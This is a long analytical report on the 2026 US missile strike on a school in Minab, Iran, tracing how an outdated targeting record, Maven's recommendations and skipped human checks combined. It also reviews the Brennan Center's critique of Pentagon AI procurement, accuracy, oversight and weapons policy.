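The lower death tolls are probably more accurate. An Iranian official said that the authorities could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, so an early list could easily have counted someone twice. The prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, cut the official total from 168 to 156 after further investigation. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. His figure is more believable because he had no obvious propaganda reason to lower the total. Most news reports call the building a girls' school, but 73 of the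 120 students on his list were boys.

Airwars includes a victim in its minimum count only if it can find a source other than the Iranian government. It has named 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission's figures are the same, though both may have relied on some of the same records. CNN's figures add up to 182, perhaps because someone added the adults to a total that already included them.

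### What was known on 1 May

Before the Pentagon announced its AI agreements, reporters had established roughly what went wrong. On 11 March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. People briefed on them said that Central Command's officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets. The agency's "target coding" still labelled the school building as a military target. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who also said the inquiry had found the United States responsible. In a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran, an official blamed a probable intelligence error about the target's location. These reports agree, but they all describe the same unfinished inquiry, so they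 do not independently confirm its findings.

The military then began a formal investigation. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

Suspicion fell on AI almost at once because the Washington Post had just reported that the Pentagon was using Maven with Claude in the war. Polskie Radio noted that it was unclear whether they were used in the school strike, and Futurism reported that the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had a role. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is loose, because a semi-autonomous drone may have to recognise its target in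 flight, whereas the school was a fixed building whose coordinates officers had set in advance.

On 18 March Albergotti reported that humans were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the targeting database. He called this an error that AI "would not be likely to make", since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Much of the article describes how the military normally handles such a target, with phrases such as "would have been" and "it's likely". It is good evidence that old intelligence caused the error, but weaker evidence about what happened to this target in the days before the strike.

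On 23 April, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, compared Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). One hit a medical facility in 2015, killing at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces misidentified them. She wrote that AI can turn bad data into mistakes faster and on a larger scale, and that keeping a person in the loop does not help if that person defers to the machine. She gave the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had labelled it with a fighter jet's icon. But she thought the Pentagon could control most of these risks by designing its decision process well, and that it had abandoned the work that would have helped.

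That work began publicly in August 2022 with a plan for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon hired about 166 people and set up new institutions to carry it out. Crootof cited a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. She wrote that under Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. She considered Minab the kind of mistake these measures were meant to prevent. She was inferring a link between the cuts and the strike, because no public account had yet shown who had reviewed the target.

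The Pentagon knew more about the strike than the public did. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, published by CNN in July, that the officer leading the investigation had submitted findings to Central Command in April. Hegseth nevertheless told Congress on 30 April that the incident "remains under investigation". When the Pentagon announced the agreements the next day, it therefore already had an account, though perhaps not a final one, of its worst known targeting error of the war.

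### How the mistake passed through the system

Later reports filled in much of the sequence of events. CNN's sources described commanders' decisions. The Los Angeles Times published a story, apparently from Bloomberg, about the military's databases, and in September Bloomberg published a long investigation citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Those people were better placed than Albergotti's sources to know what had happened, but they also spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has released nothing that outsiders could use to check their accounts.

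The first step involved no AI. The school building was once part of the base, and Iran walled it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images seen by The New York Times showed that workers had removed the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found it in a local business listing.

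An analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times story. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

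The Decoder also writes that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age does not fully explain the mistake. A picture from about 2019 would show the walls Iran had built, and Reuters could see the coloured walls in images from 2018. The analyst who wrote the note had recognised the changes in the same year. Either nobody looked closely at the imagery before the strike, or someone looked with the label "military" already in mind.

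No account suggests that AI created the false label or lost the note. Software that compared the database with public maps might have caught the discrepancy, which supports Albergotti's claim that AI could have helped. But the software would have needed access to the right information, and someone would have had to assign it that task.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the AI system Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Maven thus passed the error on, and may also have made it more convincing. An officer who sees a site on a list of recommendations may assume it has been newly assessed, when the software has only repeated an old entry. Bloomberg's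 sources said some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

The reports do not specify which part of Maven recommended the school. A database query for every Revolutionary Guard site in the province would have returned it, and so would a sophisticated model that relied on the same database entry. Maven could therefore have recommended the school using very little AI, in the narrow sense of the term.

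Review was the last chance to catch the mistake, and it failed in more than one way. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform and called for staff to verify the intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

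In March, Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. If CNN's sources are right, the system had given commanders a general reason to doubt it, an alert that the file was old. The analyst's note that the building was a school would have been much more alarming, but it was in the tool that nobody had connected.

The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before heading the Pentagon's first AI centre, told the newspaper there was no excuse for failing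 to verify intelligence. He said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

It is harder to say whether AI left too little time to catch the mistake. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists compressed timelines among the failures that the Pentagon's review identified. But the school was a fixed site, and the military had been preparing for weeks or longer, so faster list-making should, if anything, have left staff more time to check the entries. The shortage of time more likely came from the commanders' choices about how many targets they wanted at once and when to begin, though Maven made that pace feasible.

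### Why both explanations can be true

"Humans are to blame" and "AI contributed" are partly answers to different questions. Only people or institutions can bear blame, but a tool, a wall or a badly designed database can also be among the causes. If officers trusted Maven too much, that was a human failing that could not have occurred without Maven.

The false record was a more fundamental cause of the strike than Maven. If the record had been correct, Maven would probably not have recommended the school, and the strike would not have happened. Without Maven, planners working by hand could easily have put the same building on their list, because the false record would still have existed. But Maven could have made the strike more likely by quickly delivering the old entry, among many others, to people inclined to trust it.

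*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, makes a similar case. It argues that asking only whether AI mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. This argument was largely theoretical when the post appeared in July, but Bloomberg's later report of overconfidence at Central Command gave it some factual support.

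Albergotti was therefore right about where the error began, and Crootof was right that the Pentagon was responsible for the process. But Albergotti's conclusion that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong" now looks premature. The critics who thought an AI system had misidentified the school as a naval base have no evidence for that either.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference in India on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. He is very likely right, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. But neither account shows what the person making the decision had seen and checked.

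### Whether Claude worked on this target

No public evidence ties Claude to the strike on the school. Reports that the military used Claude within Maven show that staff had access to the model during the campaign. Published summaries of Bloomberg's September investigation name Maven as the system that recommended the school and do not mention Claude in connection with it.

The Decoder's article says that Claude, embedded in Maven, "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". That figure matches the number of targets that US forces struck that day, so it may be a count of strikes and not of Claude's suggestions. If Claude did suggest that many targets, the school might well have been among them.

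Claude could have been involved in a smaller way. An officer might have asked it to summarise the file on the base, and the summary would probably have repeated the false label. That is speculation, and the strike could have gone ahead without a summary. Claude also could not have found the analyst's note if the tool containing it was as isolated as the Los Angeles Times reported. If the Pentagon kept records of what staff asked Claude, they would presumably show whether it was involved, but the Pentagon has not released any.

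### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

Bloomberg's investigation provided some of the evidence Crootof had lacked. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions that changed their team's role. House Democrats had raised a similar concern about Central Command's resources in their March letter to Hegseth.

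These specialists could plausibly have caught the mistake. Looking for signs of civilian life around a target was a main part of their job, and there were many such signs in Minab. They were also less likely than targeting staff to feel pressure to complete a target list.

Hegseth's cuts probably removed a useful check, but the reports do not show that it would have worked. The wrong entry was already in the database when the Pentagon began its civilian-harm programme in 2022, and it was still there when the cuts began in 2025, so the programme evidently had not fixed it. Its staff might have noticed the school only when planners were preparing to attack it, and only if commanders had asked them to look and given them time.

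### The UN mission's finding

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...", according to EconoTimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the reports of a mistake. Before the mission reported, Crootof argued that no one is or should be criminally liable for a wartime act that no one committed wilfully. On her view, a commander who sincerely believed the building was a naval facility would not be a war criminal. But a prosecutor could argue that approving the strike despite the warnings CNN described was reckless, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

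Human Rights Watch had argued on 12 March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a different legal violation, a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to take precautions includes verifying the target before an attack, so a military can breach it without meaning to hit civilians. This argument fits the known facts more easily than the war-crime finding does. It also does not depend on whether AI was involved, because commanders must still verify targets when software compiles the list.

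### The unreleased inquiry

On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). The Pentagon had not done so by late October, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

Admiral Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was nearing its end. He said it had been "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). That description is questionable, since satellite images show that the school had its own walls and public entrances. At the same hearing he said that the strike "correlated with a US strike", the closest any official has come to accepting responsibility. He declined to go further when Representative Adam Smith pressed him.

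Four months after the strike there was still no final accounting, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). According to CNN's sources, the military normally assesses strike damage in three phases, and analysts finished the first two within a week, concluding that the United States had hit the school. In the third phase, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. The sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, including information that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes.

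The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, the agency's third-phase assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims of success, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the delay after April came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. The official's account of those failures is consistent with what reporters later learned about the databases, but it explains a slow investigation better than it explains keeping the findings from Congress.

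According to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". He accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have led to the strike, but suggested that images of missile fragments could be "AI generated".

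On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide, by 26 October, the investigation's status and a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News, which relayed the story in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), wrote that the report had been nearly finished for months.

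### Changes to targeting since the strike

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

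These changes are indirect evidence that Maven was not already checking old entries against newer information in February, since there would have been less need to add the function afterwards if it had been. Part of the military's response to an error involving too much trust in software was to use more software, which is less contradictory than it sounds. People have repeatedly failed to do the tedious work of comparing thousands of database entries with recent images and business listings, and a program that raises doubts about a target has a different effect from one that only proposes targets.

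The benefit of the new checks depends on how officers respond to the doubts they raise. If the checks had flagged one in ten of the 1,000 targets on the first day, staff would have had 100 sites to re-examine. Most would probably have turned out to be military, and people who see many false alarms tend to start dismissing them. According to CNN's sources, commanders had warnings in February and overrode them. The checks could also create false confidence if officers assume that Maven has cleared any target it doesn't flag. Shanahan warned in March of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

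The Pentagon was moving its classified work from Claude to other companies' models during the same months. The reports do not identify which models, if any, perform the new checks, so it is unclear whether the suppliers in the May agreements will do them. Even the updated Maven cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. If an analyst spots a school, someone still has to change the record, or the old label will remain when planners next draw up a list.

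## The Brennan Center's report on military AI

The Brennan Center published *The Business of Military AI* in March 2026, in the first weeks of the Iran war and before the Pentagon's May AI agreements. In it, Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon is buying AI for combat without checking whether it works, while cutting the rules and staff that could help it find out. Roughly half the report is about contracts, prices and lobbying. This reflects the work of Amos Toh, a lawyer who studies how the business of military AI is changing the conduct of war, according to his Lawfare biography.

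Many people will know the report only from the Associated Press story of 1 May. The version that SecurityWeek ran cited the report as saying that AI could help the military find and strike targets faster and organise weapons maintenance and supply lines. Toh and Ayoub attribute the claim about faster targeting to military leaders, write only that AI "may also prove useful" for supplies, and add that many such claims are untested. The agency therefore presented the military's claim as the Brennan Center's finding. It also raised concerns about privacy, machine-chosen targets and Gaza without crediting the report for any of them. Some outlets focused on the warnings. *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, by Wilkins in Futurism, opened with the risk of "civil catastrophe".

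### What the $75 billion covers

Toh and Ayoub used public records, interviews with AI and defence experts, and two federal procurement databases. Neither database covers classified contracts. One also leaves out "other transactions", the flexible agreements that the Pentagon prefers for AI prototypes. The government shut down the other database on 25 February 2026.

They estimate that the cost of AI-related programmes "could surpass $75 billion". They list five large commitments:

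- up to $22 billion for Army augmented-reality headsets
- up to $10 billion for Palantir's software agreement with the Army
- about $9 billion for the Air Force's autonomous aircraft
- $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield
- up to $9 billion for cloud computing

These add up to exactly $75 billion, which is probably how the authors arrived at the figure.

Most of these sums are ceilings or forecasts, and AI accounts for only part of each programme. The Army had committed just $71 million of Palantir's $10 billion, according to the report's appendix. The headset programme had cost around $1.5 billion by 2023 without producing an effective prototype. In 2025 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion specifically for AI. The Brennan Center explainer of 12 March goes further than the report, stating that the Pentagon "has allocated at least some $75 billion" since 2016. The evidence does not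 support that wording, although secret programmes could raise the true total.

The revenue figures are firmer. Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous drones, each earned a little over $900 million from defence contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. Since 2016 Palantir's defence revenue has typically grown by 54 per cent a year and Anduril's by 143 per cent. Both are still small beside Lockheed Martin, with $76 billion, but Toh and Ayoub argue that the influence of such companies goes beyond what they spend on politics. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI strategy. The Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts. Toh and Ayoub worry that people who profit from rapid adoption of AI are helping to decide its pace.

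### Iran and Venezuela in the two publications

The report mentions the Iran war in one sentence, which says Claude helped "analyze intelligence and identify targets" in the February strikes. It cites Albergotti's February article in Semafor and a Wall Street Journal item from the first day of the war. The notes include an article from 3 March, so the authors probably added the sentence shortly before publication.

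The Brennan Center's report gives the Venezuela raid only slightly more space. It says in one passage that the military "reportedly" used Claude there, but states this as fact a few pages later, with no better evidence. It also says the reported use led to the standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although the standoff had begun the previous autumn. The report is useful on the risks of military AI, but it adds no evidence about what AI did in either operation.

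The explainer, by the same two authors, deals with Iran directly. It contains the claims about hundreds of recommended targets and about checks on legality, and it repeats the report's main warnings for a general audience. Its evidence of errors still comes from outside the Iran war, mainly from Maven's test results in 2024 and Israel's war in Gaza. It does not mention the school in Minab, although The New York Times had published the military's preliminary findings the day before. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited the explainer in its July letter to Hegseth about the AI contracts.

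### How accurate Maven is

The report's figures for Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time. Other articles repeated the figures, including the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, but they all relied on Bloomberg and so do not independently confirm them.

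Some older results are available for comparison. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts the project's poor start in Somalia. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a much better result from about the same time. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the software performed worse when it was moved to a new landscape.

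| Test or deployment | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Maven, a week into its first combat trials | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Maven models in the Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| An Air Force system for detecting missile threats, 2021 | 25% correct | Toh and Ayoub |
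| Maven on tanks, reported in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | Toh and Ayoub |

Changes of scene explain much of the poor performance. In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The Air Force system failed because its images were taken from a different angle than those in its training data. Developers can fix a lack of suitable training images, but a single algorithm may need 10,000 labelled ones, and these are hard to collect from an enemy in advance.

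The two early results for Maven may be compatible, although they appear to conflict. Suppose that software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks. It recognises 80 of the tanks but also mislabels 1 per cent of the other objects, or 99 of them, as tanks. It has then found 80 per cent of the tanks, yet 55 per cent of its detections are wrong. For civilians, the number of other objects that it mislabels matters most, because a program that misses 40 tanks in 100 may be militarily disappointing without harming anyone by mistake. Bloomberg's figures, as Toh and Ayoub quote them, do not include that number.

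These numbers are also weak evidence about 2026, because they measure image recognition, not language models such as Claude, and the software has presumably changed since. Mande and Allen write in their CSIS paper that "by all accounts" Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but they give no accuracy rate. Image recognition also mattered less in Iran, where many targets were fixed sites already on file.

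The newer figures measure speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Mande and Allen quote an unnamed official in Manson's book who also described a fivefold gain, so the two accounts may have the same origin. If the error rate stayed the same, five times as many targets would bring five times as many errors. No accuracy figure from after 2024 appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether the software improved enough to offset the greater volume.

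### Whether people check the machine

The Pentagon usually answers concerns about accuracy by saying that a person makes the decision. Toh and Ayoub argue that automation bias weakens this safeguard, because officers may consider a computer more objective than their own judgement, especially under pressure and with incomplete information. The explainer adds that language models can make false analysis sound persuasive. Mistakes in a well-written paragraph are harder to spot than a wrong box around a truck on a screen, which an officer can easily compare with the picture.

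The report cites two articles from philosophy and ethics journals for this warning, so the warning rests more on argument than on measurements of officers at work. Manson's reporting offers more direct evidence. One officer described to her agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" According to GZERO Media, Manson also thinks the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

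The officer's remark is worrying but ambiguous. Quickly accepting a series of correct detections is efficient, but it is automation bias if the officer would also have accepted a wrong one. The Pentagon could test this by inserting known errors into a training exercise and counting how many the staff reject. It has not published results from any such test.

People can also trust software too little. Special operators in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. Kraus says that during a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Soldiers' early distrust may have been reasonable, since so many detections were wrong. The danger of trusting the software too much probably grows as it improves, because people who see it succeed hundreds of times have less reason to check the next result. Bloomberg later reported,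 based on the inquiry into the Minab strike, that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. That report is the best evidence so far that this happened in the Iran war.

### Lavender and Gospel

Toh and Ayoub's main example of failed human checks is Israel's war in Gaza. They draw on press investigations of two systems code-named Lavender and Gospel. Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The score can depend on weak clues, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phone numbers. Gospel compares phone intercepts, location data, satellite images and other intelligence to locate suspected militants.

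The Israeli military says its analysts check these tools' output against other sources. But reporters found that some analysts confirmed Lavender's recommendations with one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and others accepted them with no corroboration. Estimates of how many civilians were near a planned strike were also too low. According to the explainer, analysts were under intense pressure to approve targets quickly.

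This is stronger evidence than the philosophical articles, because it describes people who skipped checks in a real war. But it does not isolate the effect of AI, since commanders who accept more civilian deaths will cause more of them with or without software. The report's notes cite a New York Times investigation that found Israel had loosened its rules on bombing Hamas fighters, which led to many more civilian deaths.

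The comparison with American operations is also limited, because Lavender assesses individuals from patterns in their behaviour, while the publicly reported targets in Iran were mostly military sites and industrial facilities. There is no public evidence that the United States used a system like Lavender there, but it has tried something similar before. SKYNET, an intelligence programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for terrorism suspects, marked a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled to areas where militants were active, and officials put him on a watch list.

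Gaza is therefore most useful as a warning about review under pressure. A military can have a sensible rule requiring two sources and still stop following it when the list of targets gets long enough. Gaza provides little evidence of how often Maven is wrong.

### Secrecy and dependence on vendors

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, calls AI in national security a "double black box" because the systems are hard to understand and outsiders cannot inspect the institutions that use them. Toh and Ayoub add a third layer, the vendor's commercial secrets. A company may own the data and code the Pentagon would need to examine, and the public may not even be able to learn which company built the product.

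The report documents this warning better than any of its others. The Pentagon has removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance from public databases. Some of its AI agreements go to consortia of companies, and the government's auditors concluded that this makes it harder for Congress to see who receives the money. In September 2025 an Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a prototype battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did on it. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately, which it could do because somebody had tested the system and recorded its flaws.

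The report also criticizes the Pentagon's reliance on vendors to judge AI. Scale AI, which won a contract to prototype language models for mission planning, also helped develop the Pentagon's framework for testing such models. The report discusses mission planning in only a few places, including this one. Its warnings are mostly about target selection, and it gives no example of a language model producing a bad plan.

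The dispute with Anthropic gave this part of the report more weight. Government lawyers told a court that the Pentagon could not fully inspect Claude, which is close to what Toh and Ayoub had argued, and officials admitted that they had relied too heavily on one supplier. The Pentagon concluded that it needed more suppliers. Having eight makes it easier to drop any one of them, but does not by itself let the Pentagon see inside their systems. The Brennan Center, by contrast, wants contracts that give the military the data it needs to audit the products.

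### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). It was partly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. A framework issued with it banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others that it classed as "high impact", such as tracking a person for military action using only biometric markers, or classifying someone as a terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems, reduce bias and train users.

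Toh and Ayoub think that the memorandum covered software used to identify targets, but not the weapons that strike them. The high-impact examples they give concern individuals, so it is less clear that a list of Iranian military buildings would have triggered the same safeguards.

They object most to the waivers. An agency's chief AI officer could set safeguards aside for three reasons:

- following them would do exceptionally grave damage to national security
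- following them would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- following them would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

Toh and Ayoub find it hard to see how safeguards meant to reduce risks to privacy and safety could increase them. A bias test could conceivably do so if it required collecting more personal data. The third reason, an unacceptable impediment, is much broader, because almost any delay could count as one in a war. Waivers lasted a year, and officials could renew them indefinitely. Agencies also had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses but did not have to show it to Congress. The Pentagon could therefore have waived the safeguards for software used in Iran without the public knowing, though nothing shows that it did.

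President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026, about three months after the report came out and a month after the AI agreements. The White House's fact sheet on the new memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old one burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent list of prohibited and high-impact uses. It adds that the new memorandum calls for agencies to protect Americans' rights but gives them little information on how.

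A replacement policy may fill part of the gap. The new memorandum directs the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to write rules for AI in such systems, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Until those rules are in force, an officer using Maven to draw up a target list has fewer specific AI safeguards to follow than in March, when Toh and Ayoub already considered the safeguards inadequate.

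Commentators describe the direction of the change differently, but their readings are compatible. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". Klare is comparing the new approach with the freedom the administration first gave AI companies, and a government can supervise those companies more closely while putting fewer restrictions on its own military.

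### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a separate policy for weapons that can act by themselves, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, and the design has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this does not require a person to approve each attack, and human judgment about where, when and how to use the weapon may be enough.

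In a news release about the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense noted that the senior review is in addition to the testing required for every weapon. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the review has had much effect. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed it, and in 2023 it refused to say whether that had changed. Officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.

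The report also criticises changes in the directive's wording. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures such as attacks on civilians, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". The new phrase is arguably more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. But it is useful only if someone decides how much confidence is sufficient, and the directive doesn't specify this.

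Congress has made the waivers somewhat easier to monitor by requiring the Pentagon, since 2025, to report them and its reasons for them to the defence committees. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* later added provisions on legal reviews.

The directive may soon change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That period ended in early September. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could put troops and allies at risk. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according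 to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive's main requirements apply to fully autonomous weapons, and Maven is not one, so even a much stricter version would have changed little about the reported use of AI in Iran and Venezuela.

### The cuts to weapons testing

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions. Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support, but it still has 268 systems to oversee. Toh and Ayoub name an Air Force battle-management system as one that relies heavily on AI, though they do not say whether Maven is among the 268.

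The effect of the halving on AI is still a prediction, since no public case yet shows a faulty AI system reaching troops because the office had too few people. The report instead gives examples of problems that realistic tests can reveal. A Navy exercise with drone boats off California led to a safety stand-down because software from two contractors did not work well together. When the Army tested its augmented-reality headset, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical impairment. Drones that American start-ups had sent to Ukraine failed to fly as far as advertised, and Russian jamming defeated them.

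People found all these faults by using the equipment in something like real conditions. A small testing office could still find faults this obvious, but it would have more trouble with a language model that gives a slightly different answer each time and that the supplier replaces every few months.

### What Toh and Ayoub recommend

The Brennan Center's report recommended that the White House close the loopholes in the 2024 memorandum by limiting waivers to serious and specific security concerns and requiring a plan to bring each system into compliance. It also recommended that agencies publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems. Trump later decided to replace the memorandum, but officials could still adopt these proposals in the new rules.

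The Brennan Center's report recommends that the Pentagon expand its testing office, extend realistic tests to more AI programmes, and negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems.

The report's list for Congress is longer. It includes writing AI safeguards into law, letting autonomous weapons skip senior review only in real emergencies, and banning weapons that cannot meet the standard for human judgement. Congress would also stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Contractors would have to disclose their costs on contracts worth $750,000 or more, instead of $10 million or more. Congress would also hire its own technical experts to depend less on the industry for advice.

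Some lawmakers moved in a similar direction. In June, Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would require the Pentagon to review and verify autonomous weapons and AI. The bill would also set a policy on "maximizing autonomy", so its sponsors evidently see review and rapid adoption as compatible. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

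### The case for moving faster

Defence officials and technology companies reply that delay also harms people. Hegseth has called the Pentagon's purchasing of new weapons "unacceptably slow". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that the West has already lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. General Chris Donahue, who led the XVIII Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would make the choice for the United States. Palantir profits from faster purchases, but that does not make the argument wrong. If China can find and strike ships in minutes and the United States needs hours, careful procedures will not protect American sailors.

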